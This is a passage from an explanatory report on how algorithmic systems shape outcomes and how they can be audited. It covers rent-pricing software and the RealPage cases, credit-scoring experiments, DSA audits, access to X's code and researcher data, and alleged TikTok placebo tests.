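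Calder-Wang and Kim distinguish between pricing software that helps each landlord respond faster to changes in demand and software that coordinates landlords by recommending the rents that are most profitable for all its users together. In a boom, both would make adopters charge more and leave more flats empty, so comparing adopters with other landlords cannot distinguish the two effects. In a recession, faster responses would mean lower rents and fuller buildings, whereas coordination would still mean higher rents.

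In 2009, at the worst of the recession, landlords who had adopted the software charged about 4 per cent less than similar landlords without it. In 2015 they charged nearly 3 per cent more, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. There is fairly strong evidence that the software helped landlords cut rents in the recession, since three estimation methods gave the same result. The evidence for an accompanying rise in occupancy is weaker, because only one of the three showed a statistically significant increase.

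Adopters' buildings were newer and more luxurious, so these comparisons could partly reflect which landlords chose the software. One of the three methods addresses this with an instrument based on how common pricing software was in the other cities where a building's management company operated. A company that operated in cities with many adopters was more likely to adopt the software everywhere, for reasons that should have little to do with any one building.

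To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods in the same city. Where the share of flats using YieldStar was 10 percentage points higher, YieldStar users charged about 0.4 per cent more and had occupancy 0.4 points lower. For LRO, rents were 0.7 per cent higher and occupancy was 0.6 points lower. Strong local demand would have raised both rents and occupancy, so it cannot easily explain the pattern, but higher costs could.

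The final step was to test directly which kind of pricing fits the data better:

1. Estimate how renters in ten cities choose between buildings, and therefore how many tenants each building would lose by raising its rent.
2. Calculate the markup that each landlord would charge if it maximised its own profit, and the markup if all users of the same software maximised their joint profit.
3. Subtract each markup from the actual rent to get the cost that each theory implies.
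4. Check which set of implied costs is less related to things that should affect markups but not costs, such as how many similar buildings are nearby.

For the years before the merger, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among YieldStar users and among LRO users, but gave no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For the years after the merger, it could not distinguish full coordination among all RealPage customers from competition, perhaps because RealPage kept running the two products separately.

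Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $24.90 a month to the average adopter's rent in 2019, or about 1.4 per cent. Across 4.2 million flats, that is $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion a year. Their higher estimate of $53 a month is for a hypothetical case in which users of both products coordinated fully.

The test identifies a pattern of prices but not its cause. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software and say they did not detect any act of coordination. Landlords who share software might also share information in other ways. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper, describes a method for separating the effect of pooled information from that of collusion.

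Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, point to a lack of spare capacity as a reason the estimated increase could be so small even if landlords were behaving like a single firm. A 100-flat building with five vacancies can take at most five tenants from a rival that raises its rent, so nearly full buildings barely compete and have little to gain from colluding. An article published by PYMNTS likewise argues that this can explain the small estimate. Froeb and colleagues also find that sharing occupancy data can strengthen competition.

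Calder-Wang and Kim's own figures suggest another explanation. A tenant who leaves a building in their data has a 79 per cent chance of moving to rental housing outside the data, such as a smaller building. If a third of the remaining 21 per cent go to buildings with pricing software, adopters as a group recapture only about 7 per cent of the tenants that any one of them loses, and would still lose the other 93 per cent if they coordinated.

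### Why a shared vendor can have more power than any client

Performative power averages the change over all participants, so a firm that deals with few of them has little power. In a city of 100,000 rented flats, a landlord who owns 200 and raises their rents by 10 per cent would raise the city's average rent by about 0.02 per cent. If a software vendor recommended the same increase for 30,000 flats and its clients accepted 85 per cent of the recommendations, the average would rise by 2.55 per cent, more than a hundred times as much. RealPage's clients reportedly accept 80 to 90 per cent of its recommendations.

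The vendor's clients would also lose fewer tenants than a landlord acting alone. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building loses about 3.3 per cent of its tenants if it alone raises its rent by 1 per cent, but that the buildings in their data lose only 1.3 per cent if they all do so. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) assumes that the loss for a vendor's clients falls linearly between two such figures as their share of the market grows. With Calder-Wang and Kim's latest estimates, the clients of a vendor serving half the market would lose about 2.3 per cent of their tenants.

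Measures of market concentration can miss this power if they count only owners. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, and the US Justice Department treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In Seattle, the index is 61 for apartment owners (equivalent to 164 equal-sized firms), 287 for management companies, and 2,796 for pricing software (equivalent to fewer than four equal-sized firms).

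The vendor's influence is much larger than any one client's because the clients' individual powers add up, as they do when firms collude, but the landlords need not agree on anything. A vendor that raises rents in many buildings at once and then counts the tenants who leave will estimate a loss closer to 1.3 per cent than to 3.3, the same mistake the two shops made when their prices moved in step. It may then recommend high rents to every client while trying to maximise each one's individual profit. Calder-Wang and Kim list several possible causes of the pattern they found, including correlated experiments and software explicitly programmed to maximise joint profit.

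The size of a vendor's client base does not determine whether its tool will raise or lower prices, since hosts who adopted Airbnb's tool charged less. Clients can also reject recommendations or leave. Calder-Wang and Kim cite an argument by the economist Joseph Harrington that vendors should want to recommend competitive prices, because inflated ones could deter new customers. They reply that a vendor might keep existing customers by raising their profits.

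The German study leaves this question open because it had no data on which software each station used. Harrington (2024) reports that a2i Systems' software was widely adopted there. The rise in margins may partly reflect a shared vendor if neighbouring stations used the same product, but it is more like the result from the simulations of independent algorithms if they used different ones.

### The RealPage case

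Renters began suing RealPage in October 2022. The suits accused the company and about 50 large apartment owners and managers of using its software to collude on rents (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

US courts treat plain price-fixing between competitors as illegal whatever its effects. For less clear-cut arrangements, they apply the "rule of reason", which requires evidence of harm to competition. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court hearing the renters' case chose the rule of reason because landlords had joined the alleged scheme at different times, had not communicated directly and had not handed all their decisions to the software, and the scheme had no way to punish those who departed from it. A measured effect on rents could therefore matter a great deal to the outcome.

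The renters' case was settled before the court decided who was right, and the defendants deny wrongdoing. Strupp reports that a court filing of 15 October 2026 records final approval of the settlements. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the fund is $359,925,000 and the defendants also agreed to change their business practices. Spread over 4.2 million flats, the fund comes to about $86 each, or three and a half months of the markup that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for 2019. This comparison gives a sense of scale, but the sum is not evidence of how much rents rose, because a settlement also reflects the cost and risk of a trial.

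The US Justice Department brought its own case against RealPage in August 2024 and later added six large landlords as defendants. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, the settlement it proposed with RealPage on 24 November 2025 would require the company to stop using competitors' non-public information to calculate recommendations, avoid discussing such information at user meetings, and remove software features that limit rent decreases.

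Several states are pursuing separate claims. The landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine of them $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves the states' claims with nothing to resolve, and that the states have asked the court to reject that argument.

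The settlement also creates a possible natural experiment. If shared data had been keeping rents up, the rents charged by RealPage's clients should fall relative to those charged by other landlords once the software stops using the data, and should fall most where RealPage has the most clients. However, other landlords might cut their rents in response, which would make the comparison understate the effect. Rents could also stay high if the software had already learned from the shared data to treat tenants as insensitive to price.

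## Credit scoring: randomised loans, disclosed scores and simulated lenders

Suppose a bank adopts a new credit model and the default rate among its borrowers rises from 10 to 12 per cent. Several explanations would fit:

- The model set higher interest rates for some borrowers, who then could not keep up their repayments.
- Applicants learned what raises a score and changed their behaviour, without becoming more likely to repay.
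- The new rates put off careful borrowers, so a riskier group of people applied.
- The bank began approving people it used to reject, whose defaults it would never have seen before.

The bank cannot tell from its ordinary records which explanation is right, and several could be true at once. Experiments can separate them by changing one thing at a time, such as the price of a loan or what applicants know about the score.

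### Separating the price of a loan from who accepts it

A bank could allow for the effect of interest rates by predicting default separately for each rate it might charge, as Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest. But banks usually charge riskier people more, so a simple comparison of borrowers at different rates mixes the effect of the rate with differences between the borrowers. Even offering rates at random would not fully solve the problem, because people who accept a high rate may differ from those who accept a low one.

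Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Observing Unobservables*, randomised the interest rate on loans twice. In 2003 a South African company that typically lent at about 200 per cent a year sent letters to 57,533 former customers with good repayment records. Each letter offered a randomly chosen monthly rate, at or below the customer's usual one, and 4,348 people took out a loan. After the company had approved each loan and the customer had chosen its size, a computer revealed a lower rate than the letter had promised to 41 per cent of these borrowers.

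Some invented default rates show how this separates the two effects. Suppose 15 per cent of borrowers default when the letter offers an interest rate of 10 per cent a month and they pay that rate. When the letter offers 10 per cent but they pay 5 per cent, 13 per cent default. The same offer attracted both groups, so the lower interest rate must account for the 2-point difference. When the letter offers 5 per cent and they pay 5 per cent, 12 per cent default. This group pays the same interest rate as the second, so the remaining 1-point difference comes from who accepted the offer.

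The company also promised a randomly chosen 47 per cent of borrowers that, if they stayed in good standing, they would keep their contract rate on any further loans for a year. The table gives the effects on the share of loans in collection, which usually meant payments were at least three months behind. On average, 12 per cent of loans were in collection. The intervals are approximate because they use the study's rounded standard errors.

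| Randomised term | Effect on share of loans in collection | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the letter, per extra point a month | +0.7 points | −0.3 to +1.7 |
| Rate in the contract, per extra point a month | +0.1 points | −0.9 to +1.1 |
| Promise of cheaper future loans | −2.5 points | −4.9 to −0.1 |

The promise reduced default by 13 to 21 per cent, depending on the measure. People's repayments therefore depended on how the lender would treat them next time. A credit score that gives reliable borrowers cheaper loans creates a similar incentive, so a new model could change default rates just by changing how much it rewards good repayment.

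The evidence on price is weaker. The average discount was 3.5 percentage points a month, and the interval for its effect on the share of loans in collection runs from a cut of almost 4 points to a rise of about 3. There was also no clear sign that higher offered rates attracted riskier people, but these customers had all repaid earlier loans, and new applicants might vary more in risk.

No letter offered a rate above the customer's usual one. J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials on poverty, reports that rates above the lender's standard reduced both borrowing and repayment in a related study by Karlan and Zinman. A model that charges risky applicants unusually high rates could therefore affect default more than the discounts did.

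### Giving loans to people the lender had rejected

The decision to lend can also change the facts a credit model will later use. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, tested this at eight branches of the same South African company in 2004. Loan officers divided the new applicants they had rejected into 705 hopeless cases and 787 borderline ones. A computer then randomly selected 325 of the borderline applicants for approval, with better odds for those with higher scores. The applicants did not know about the experiment.

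Interviewers who did not know about the experiment visited the applicants' households six to twelve months later. Applicants whom the computer had approved were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those it had left rejected, and their households were 5.8 percentage points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. The approved applicants also reported somewhat more stress, although that difference could be due to chance. The officers gave loans to only 53 per cent of the people the computer approved, so the effects on those who borrowed were probably about twice as large.

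Lenders commonly use employment and income to make credit decisions. If being rejected for a loan causes someone to lose their job, the next rejection can therefore look justified, even if the person would have repaid the first loan.

A year after the experiment, approved applicants were also 7.6 percentage points more likely to have a credit score, because some applicants who were not approved had too little borrowing history for the credit bureau to score. Among people with scores, the average did not change detectably. An analyst who looked only at average scores would have missed that the loans added people to the data.

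### Showing borrowers their scores

Lenders can influence borrowers without changing any loan. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, tested the effect of telling people about their FICO score, a credit score that many US lenders use. The study covered 406,994 customers of the student lender Sallie Mae. From June 2015 all of them could see their score on the company's website, but a randomly chosen 90 per cent also received emails saying it was available. Most of them got an email every quarter for two years, while a smaller group got only the first three.

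After a year, 17.5 per cent of the control group had a payment at least 30 days late in the previous six months. The share was 0.7 percentage points lower in the main email group. That group's average score was 0.7 points higher than the control group's average of 676. Sallie Mae could therefore change the rate of late payment among these customers by 0.7 percentage points by sending emails, which is a lower bound on its performative power over that outcome.

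The emails raised the share of people who looked at their score page by only 8.1 percentage points, so the effect on those who looked may have been much larger. Homonoff and colleagues estimate that looking at the page cut late payments by 9 percentage points among people who looked only because of the emails. This assumes the emails worked only by getting people to look. If some people paid on time because an email from their lender reminded them of their debts, the estimate is too high. The group that stopped receiving emails did just as well as the others a year later, which suggests repeated reminders were not the main cause, though the first few could still have mattered.

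The effect on late payments had faded by the end of the second year and was no longer statistically significant, but most of the gain in scores remained. In a survey that fewer than 1 per cent of the customers completed, people who had received the emails were less likely to overestimate their score. Some may have paid more promptly after learning that their credit was worse than they thought.

The experiment measures the effect of drawing attention to a score, not of changing the formula behind it. It is also not an example of people gaming a model, because payment history makes up 35 per cent of a FICO score and someone who starts paying on time has become a more reliable borrower.

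### Gaming a phone-based score

Applicants can change other inputs more easily without becoming more likely to repay. In many developing countries, digital lenders score people by how they use their phones. If people who send many texts tend to repay, an applicant can send more texts to get a bigger loan.

In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) report that such lenders increasingly face this problem and that several have restricted lending because of it. They also cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which wanting a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. These reports show that real applicants respond to scoring rules, but they don't measure how large the response is.

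To measure the response, the researchers built an app for an experiment in Kenya. The app recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to randomly assigned rules, such as a reward for each outgoing call. Average weekly payments were close to the size of a typical digital loan at the time, about $4.80.

Their main model assumes that each further change in behaviour costs more effort than the last. Let x₀ be the number of texts someone would normally send, x the number they send under the rule, β the reward per text and c a measure of how quickly the effort grows. The person chooses x to maximise

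βx − (c/2)(x − x₀)²

The person's best choice is x = x₀ + β/c. If the reward β is 10 shillings per text, someone with a c of 2 sends five extra texts and someone with a c of 5 sends two. Each unit of β changes a person's behaviour by 1/c, so the experiment estimates something close to sensitivity.

Gaming damages the ranking of applicants mainly because people differ in c. If everyone had the same c, everyone would send, say, five extra texts, and the lender could subtract five. Björkegren and colleagues found large differences between people, and those who described themselves as good with technology could change their behaviour more easily. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming.

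Björkegren and colleagues used these estimates to train rules that account for gaming, for example by giving less weight to behaviour that people can easily fake. Participants then earned money if the app classified them as, say, a high earner, and some were told more about how the app decided. Disclosing the rule cut the predictive performance of standard rules by an average of 17 per cent, and that of the rules that accounted for gaming by 6 per cent. The researchers estimate that once everyone has adjusted, moving from secret rules to disclosed ones would reduce predictive performance by less than 8 per cent.

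The app paid rewards and made no loans, so the experiment cannot show how gaming affects default. Borrowers might try harder to game the score when a larger loan is at stake, or less hard if they have to guess the rule. The results are the best evidence here that a published scoring rule can change its own inputs, but the percentages apply to these participants and rewards.

### Deleting default records in Chile

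In 2012 a legal change in Chile stopped credit bureaus from reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, used it as a natural experiment to study what happens when every lender's information changes at once, which experiments with one lender or app cannot show.

Suppose 80 of 100 people have clean records and a default risk of 5 per cent, while 20 have recorded defaults and a risk of 30 per cent. A lender that can see the records expects 4 defaults in the first group and 6 in the second. A lender that cannot see them must assign all 100 people the same risk, 10 per cent. Deleting the records therefore doubles the predicted risk of people with clean records, although nothing about them has changed.

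Liberman and colleagues predicted each borrower's risk with and without the deleted information, then compared how borrowing changed depending on whether the predicted risk rose or fell. Borrowing fell by 6.4 per cent among people whose predicted risk rose and increased by 11.8 per cent among those whose predicted risk fell. Total borrowing fell by 3.5 per cent.

This is close to comparing the distribution map at two settings, because the law changed the inputs to models across a whole market. But the measured outcome is borrowing, which depends on what lenders offer as well as what people want. The estimates are good evidence that changing a score's inputs changes who gets credit, and therefore whose repayments lenders can observe. They do not show that a given borrower became more or less likely to repay.

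### Simulated lenders

None of these studies randomised the decisions of a machine-learning lender. The South African company combined a credit score with its officers' judgement, and the Kenyan app did not make loans. Much of the research on how machine learning would affect borrowers therefore relies on calculations from old records.

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) trained traditional and machine-learning models to predict default on US mortgages. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers would be less likely than others to benefit from a switch to machine learning. In their model of the mortgage market, the switch also widened differences in interest rates between and within groups. The study used data from real loans, but the switch was hypothetical, so it cannot show how borrowers respond to a real one.

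Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how loans change credit scores. In their simulation with FICO data, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p)

The average change in score is positive only if p is more than two-thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a p of 80 per cent, so the loans it wants to make raise scores on average. A fairness rule that led it to lend to people with a p of 60 per cent would lower their scores by an average of 15 points. Liu and colleagues showed that a rule meant to help a group can harm it, but the result depends on the assumed gains and losses.

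The South African approvals offer a rough comparison. About 71.5 per cent of the borderline borrowers repaid in full, and at that rate the formula predicts an average gain of 11 points per borrower. Only about half of the approved applicants got loans, so the average gain across all of them would be 5 or 6 points. The experiment detected no change, but its interval extended to a loss of 11 points, so it was too imprecise to test a prediction this small. South African scores may also respond differently from the simulated ones.

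Perdomo and colleagues likewise chose how strongly applicants respond in their credit simulation, so the simulation does not show how real applicants react. The Kenyan experiment shows how researchers could estimate such a response, but a bank can learn little about the effort of paying down a credit card from the effort of sending extra texts.

### Defaults that nobody sees

Lenders' records also lack outcomes for rejected applicants, who have no loan to default on, a problem known as selective labels. The table breaks down the earlier example of a bank that lends to the 60 best-scoring of 100 applicants.

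| Applicants, best scores first | Would default if given a loan | Gets a loan? | Defaults recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 21–40 | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| 41–60 | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| 61–80 | 5 | No | Unknown |
| 81–100 | 9 | No | Unknown |
| Total | 20 | 60 loans | 6 |

If the bank lowers its cutoff and lends to the top 80 applicants, it records 11 defaults, and its recorded default rate rises from 10 to almost 14 per cent even though no applicant behaves differently.

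If the bank filled the gap by extending the trend, it would underestimate defaults among the rejected applicants. Defaults rise from 1 to 2 to 3 in the groups it can see, which suggests 4 and 5 in the other two, or 9 in total. The true total is 14, but the bank couldn't discover the error from its own records.

Retraining can make matters worse. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) give an extreme example in which every applicant would repay. One feature equals −1 for 90 per cent of applicants and 1 for the other 10 per cent. The model can either favour applicants with a 1 or treat everyone alike, and with complete data the best option is to treat everyone alike. But a lender that starts with any model favouring a 1 lends only to those applicants, all of whom repay. When it retrains on their records alone, it gives the feature the largest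 weight allowed.

The lender ends up as far from the right model as the permitted range allows, even though its decisions changed nobody's behaviour. The example proves that this can happen but doesn't show that it is common. A model that could also predict a high repayment rate for everybody might avoid this outcome.

Their remedy uses the features of rejected applicants, which the lender does know. Suppose an accepted applicant has a 70 per cent chance of repaying, a rejected one is 2 units away on the lender's features, and the chance of repaying changes by at most 10 points per unit. The rejected applicant's chance is then between 50 and 90 per cent. The lender retrains on actual outcomes for the people it accepted and on pessimistic estimates, within such limits, for the people it rejected.

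The paper also shows how missing labels interact with the population's response. Let κ be the largest error that the missing labels cause in one round of retraining. Let η be εβ/γ, the factor from the retraining theorem by which each round shrinks the distance between two models. If η is below 1, the lender's models eventually stay within

κ/(1 − η)

of the stable model that complete data would produce. If η is 0.5, the eventual error is at most twice the error from one round. If η is 0.9, it can be ten times as large. A lender whose applicants respond strongly therefore has more to lose from missing labels.

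Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lender with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The method came closer to the stable model than the others they tried, including retraining on accepted applicants alone. Reusing records from earlier deployments barely helped, because those records also left out the people the lender had rejected. As in the earlier simulations, the researchers set the strength of the response themselves. In the main experiments, they also assumed that a person's chance of repaying depended only on their credit score, not on the lender's model.

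The method requires an estimate of how quickly the chance of repaying can change between similar people. A lender with a strict cutoff cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone, because the change might be faster below the cutoff, as it is in the table. Valdrighi and colleagues also tried estimating it from a small number of applicants accepted at random. The method can reduce the number of random approvals a lender needs, but cannot eliminate them.

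### Randomising near the cutoff

Random approvals cost least among applicants about whom the lender is nearly indifferent. Suppose a bank earns £100 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses £400 on each default. If the chance of default is d, its expected profit in pounds is

100(1 − d) − 400d = 100 − 500d

This is zero when d is 20 per cent, so the bank normally approves people with a predicted risk below that. It could run an experiment as follows:

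1. Select applicants with predicted risks between 16 and 24 per cent.
2. Approve half of them at random, all on the same terms.
3. Record which approved applicants default, and compare the results with the model's predictions on each side of the cutoff.
4. Use credit bureau data to compare approved and rejected applicants on outcomes that do not require a loan from this bank, such as late payments to other lenders.

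Step 3 fills in missing labels, and step 4 measures how the bank's decision affects people. The bank cannot measure how it affects default on its own loans by comparing approved and rejected applicants, because rejected applicants have no such loan. To find out whether its prices cause default, it would have to randomise the interest rate among approved borrowers, as the South African company did.

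The formula for randomised predictions gives the required sample size. If 20 per cent of rejected applicants pay another lender late and approval raises this to 25 per cent, the bank needs about 1,100 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

If the 2,200 applicants' risks are spread evenly across the band and the model predicts them correctly, the average applicant is 2 percentage points from the cutoff. A decision that goes against the usual rule then costs the bank an average of £10. About half the random decisions will go against the rule, so the total cost is £11,000. Widening the band to between 12 and 28 per cent would double the cost to £22,000 for the same number of applicants. However, the bank could recruit them about twice as fast.

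Approving borderline applicants at random can even make money if the cutoff was too strict. In the South African experiment, 71.5 per cent of the borderline borrowers repaid in full, compared with 76.4 per cent of those the company approved normally. Karlan and Zinman estimate that the 172 borderline loans still earned about $32 each, or roughly $5,500 in total, so the company had been rejecting profitable customers. They describe the exact figures as speculative. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* describes a lender in Manila that also accepted some borderline applicants at random.

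The South African repayment rate is still based on selective labels, because the officers chose which of the computer's approvals to honour. About 123 of the 172 borrowers repaid in full. If none of the other 153 approved applicants would have repaid, the rate for the whole group would be 38 per cent, and if all of them would have, it would be 85 per cent. To measure the rate precisely, a lender has to make sure its staff follow the random decisions.

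Even a perfectly run experiment near the cutoff gives little information about people far below it. In the table of 100 applicants, random approvals among numbers 61 to 80 would show a default rate of 25 per cent, up from 15 per cent in the group above. Extending that trend would suggest 35 per cent for the last 20 applicants, but their true rate is 45 per cent. The South African company never made any of the 705 applicants it considered hopeless eligible for a loan, so the experiment could not show whether they would have repaid or how a loan would have affected them.

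A bank could approve a small random share of all the applicants it would otherwise reject, including the riskiest. If their true default rate were 45 per cent, the bank could estimate it to within about 10 percentage points from 100 such loans, at an average loss of £125 each, or £12,500 in total. About 45 borrowers would default, many of whom the bank had expected to be unable to repay. The damage to their credit records would be a more serious harm to them than the financial loss would be to the bank.

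Secret random approvals also cannot show how people would respond to a change in the rule. The South African applicants did not know that the company had relaxed its standards, so they had no reason to behave differently, and nobody new had a reason to apply. If a lender announced a lower cutoff, riskier people might apply. To measure this effect, the lender would have to announce different rules in different areas and compare who applied and who repaid.

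## What auditors can obtain and how an audit would run

The South African lender let researchers randomise its loans and follow up the applicants. Few companies give outsiders this much access, and the kind of access auditors have determines which effects they can measure.

### Four levels of access

Without the company's help, an auditor can read public pages or run bots. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three pairs of automated TikTok accounts watched videos for ten days. The accounts in each pair had the same interests, but one posed as a minor and the other as an adult. The researchers found no sign that TikTok matched formal adverts, which advertisers pay it to promote, to the minors' interests. Other commercial posts, such as influencers' promotions, did match them. The study covered 7,095 videos but only six accounts, so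 it gives little indication of how much the results vary between accounts. Bots can measure exposure, meaning what a system shows to an account with a given history, but not whether a teenager who sees a promotion buys the product.

An auditor can recruit volunteers to measure human responses. Browser extensions such as Powermeter randomise what volunteers see, which gives a lower bound on performative power over those people. Volunteers can also donate their usage records, but these cannot be used to determine what the volunteers would have done under a different system.

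Company records cover far more people. An auditor can search the records for fair comparisons, such as between people just above and just below a cutoff, but only for changes the company has already made. An auditor who can run experiments inside the system can choose the change and assign whole groups of people to it.

| Access | What an auditor can estimate | What the auditor cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
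| Public pages and bots | How exposure depends on an account's history and settings | How people respond |
| Volunteers' browsers | A lower bound on power over the volunteers, for changes an extension can make | Effects in phone apps, or on people who post |
| Company records | A lower bound from past changes, and the effect of predictions on outcomes if the company logged both | Effects of changes the company never made |
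| Experiments inside the system | A lower bound from any change the company agrees to deploy, including effects that spread between people | Effects of untested changes |

### What audits under the Digital Services Act have checked

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" they create, such as harm to elections or to children, and undergo an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which date from late 2024.

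One rule requires platforms that offer several recommendation options to let users choose between them. The accounting firm EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings influenced them, but the review found no measure of how much. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the options were available and easy to reach. KPMG, which audited TikTok, asked whether the options had worked throughout the audit period and reported that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender.

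KPMG reached a negative conclusion on this point, while EY ran easier checks and reached positive ones. Solarova and colleagues suggest that the results may reflect the auditors' methods more than the platforms' conduct. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, so the auditors have little incentive to attempt the harder test.

The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once. These techniques suit accounting controls, which rarely change, better than they suit a recommender that constantly retrains. None of the checks in the review measured how a recommender changed people's behaviour, although the confidential versions of the reports may contain more detail.

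The latest reports have the same limitation. Scott and Jahangir (2026) caution in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. Auditors do sometimes reject a client's arguments. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to introduce site-wide age checks.

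### Reading X's code

X has voluntarily published much of its recommender's code, and Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 version. The code has about 615,000 lines, so they started with the finished feed and traced each component back to whatever produced it. They set aside code that the current product never runs, and recorded a dead end wherever they reached something X had not published.

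They found 13 gaps in the public code, including the ranking models, the prompts Grok uses to label posts, and the values of 30 weights. These weights set how much each predicted reaction, such as a like or a reply, adds to a post's score. They are all zero in the public code because X sets the real values elsewhere. The code also multiplies the score of a reply from someone the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75 twice, reducing it to about 56 per cent, but X may use other multipliers in practice. An auditor can therefore learn which mechanisms exist but not how strong they are.

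The code helps define the action set, because X can change each weight. If X could set each of the 30 weights to just two values, there would be more than a billion (2³⁰) possible combinations, too many for any auditor to test. Even the complete code would not show how people respond to a feed.

Published code also goes out of date. Elon Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public version that Bekavac and Mayer studied has had only two substantial updates since its release. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for viewers who followed them and by two for other viewers. The 2025 product no longer uses these boosts. If X disclosed when it removed them and how many people saw subscribers' posts before and after, an auditor could use the change as a natural experiment.

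### Researchers' access to data

Under Article 40(12) of the DSA, researchers can apply to these companies for data that are already public. For non-public data, they apply to a national regulator under Article 40(4).

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing access to public data. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, the Commission found that X's access costs unlawfully restricted research and said that platforms may not refuse applicants solely for lacking an institutional affiliation. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, as Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports.

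The conditions for non-public data are much stricter. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises them from a talk by Katrin Weller. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interests, study a systemic risk, meet demanding security standards and apply separately for each platform. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision. For most platforms, that country is Ireland.

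Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their attempt to get TikTok data on paid political content. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day applications opened, and the Irish regulator rejected them on 19 February 2026. They had failed five of seven requirements, including proof that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure that requires a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer.

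Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns reports that they had approved none by mid-September.

Researchers have also asked for records of platforms' A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a product. These records would be especially valuable because each test could provide a lower bound on performative power without a new experiment. An auditor would need a complete list of the tests from a given period, since a company could otherwise hand over only those that showed small effects. Platforms may resist such requests. According to a summary of Annabell (2026) in *Regulating a floating signifier*, the law never defines "data", and platforms interpret the word narrowly, as predefined and aggregated datasets. Article 40 covers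 only access to data, so researchers cannot use it to make a platform run a new experiment.

### The TikTok placebo allegations

TikTok offers a tool, Algo Refresh, for resetting a user's recommendations. New York's lawsuit against the company alleges that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of people who tried to use the tool, including children, a version that did nothing. The suit says TikTok compared these people with users of the working tool to study time spent on the app and advertising revenue, according to *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026). The suit also quotes an employee who objected that the tool was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

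TikTok replied that, like most companies, it regularly tests features to understand how they work in the real world. It has broadly denied New York's allegations in court.

A placebo group would have helped TikTok measure the reset tool's effect. People who reset their recommendations may already be unhappy with the app, and resetting them may itself change how they use it. Comparing people given a working button with people given a fake one separates the effect of the changed feed from both influences. But if the allegations are true, TikTok obtained this comparison by deceiving people who were trying to avoid unwanted or harmful videos.

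TikTok could have avoided the deception by inviting a random half of users to try the tool and giving a working version to everyone who pressed the button, much as Sallie Mae randomised emails about credit scores. This would have required more people, because many would ignore the invitation.

The alleged test also shows why auditors need to check whether a setting works. An auditor who confirmed only that the button was available and easy to find would have approved the placebo. To detect it, the auditor would have needed to compare feeds after people pressed the button or obtain TikTok's list of experiments. The results would also have been of limited use for a safety audit, because time spent and revenue do not show whether the working tool reduced exposure to harmful videos.

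A holdout can raise similar concerns even if nobody actively intervenes. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, describes a Bloomberg report that TikTok kept a safety change from 10 per cent of its US users, about 15 million people, to measure engagement. One of them was a teenager who later died. His death alone does not show what the change would have prevented, but withholding a protection can expose people to serious harm, and they should not bear that risk without knowing it.

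### An audit protocol

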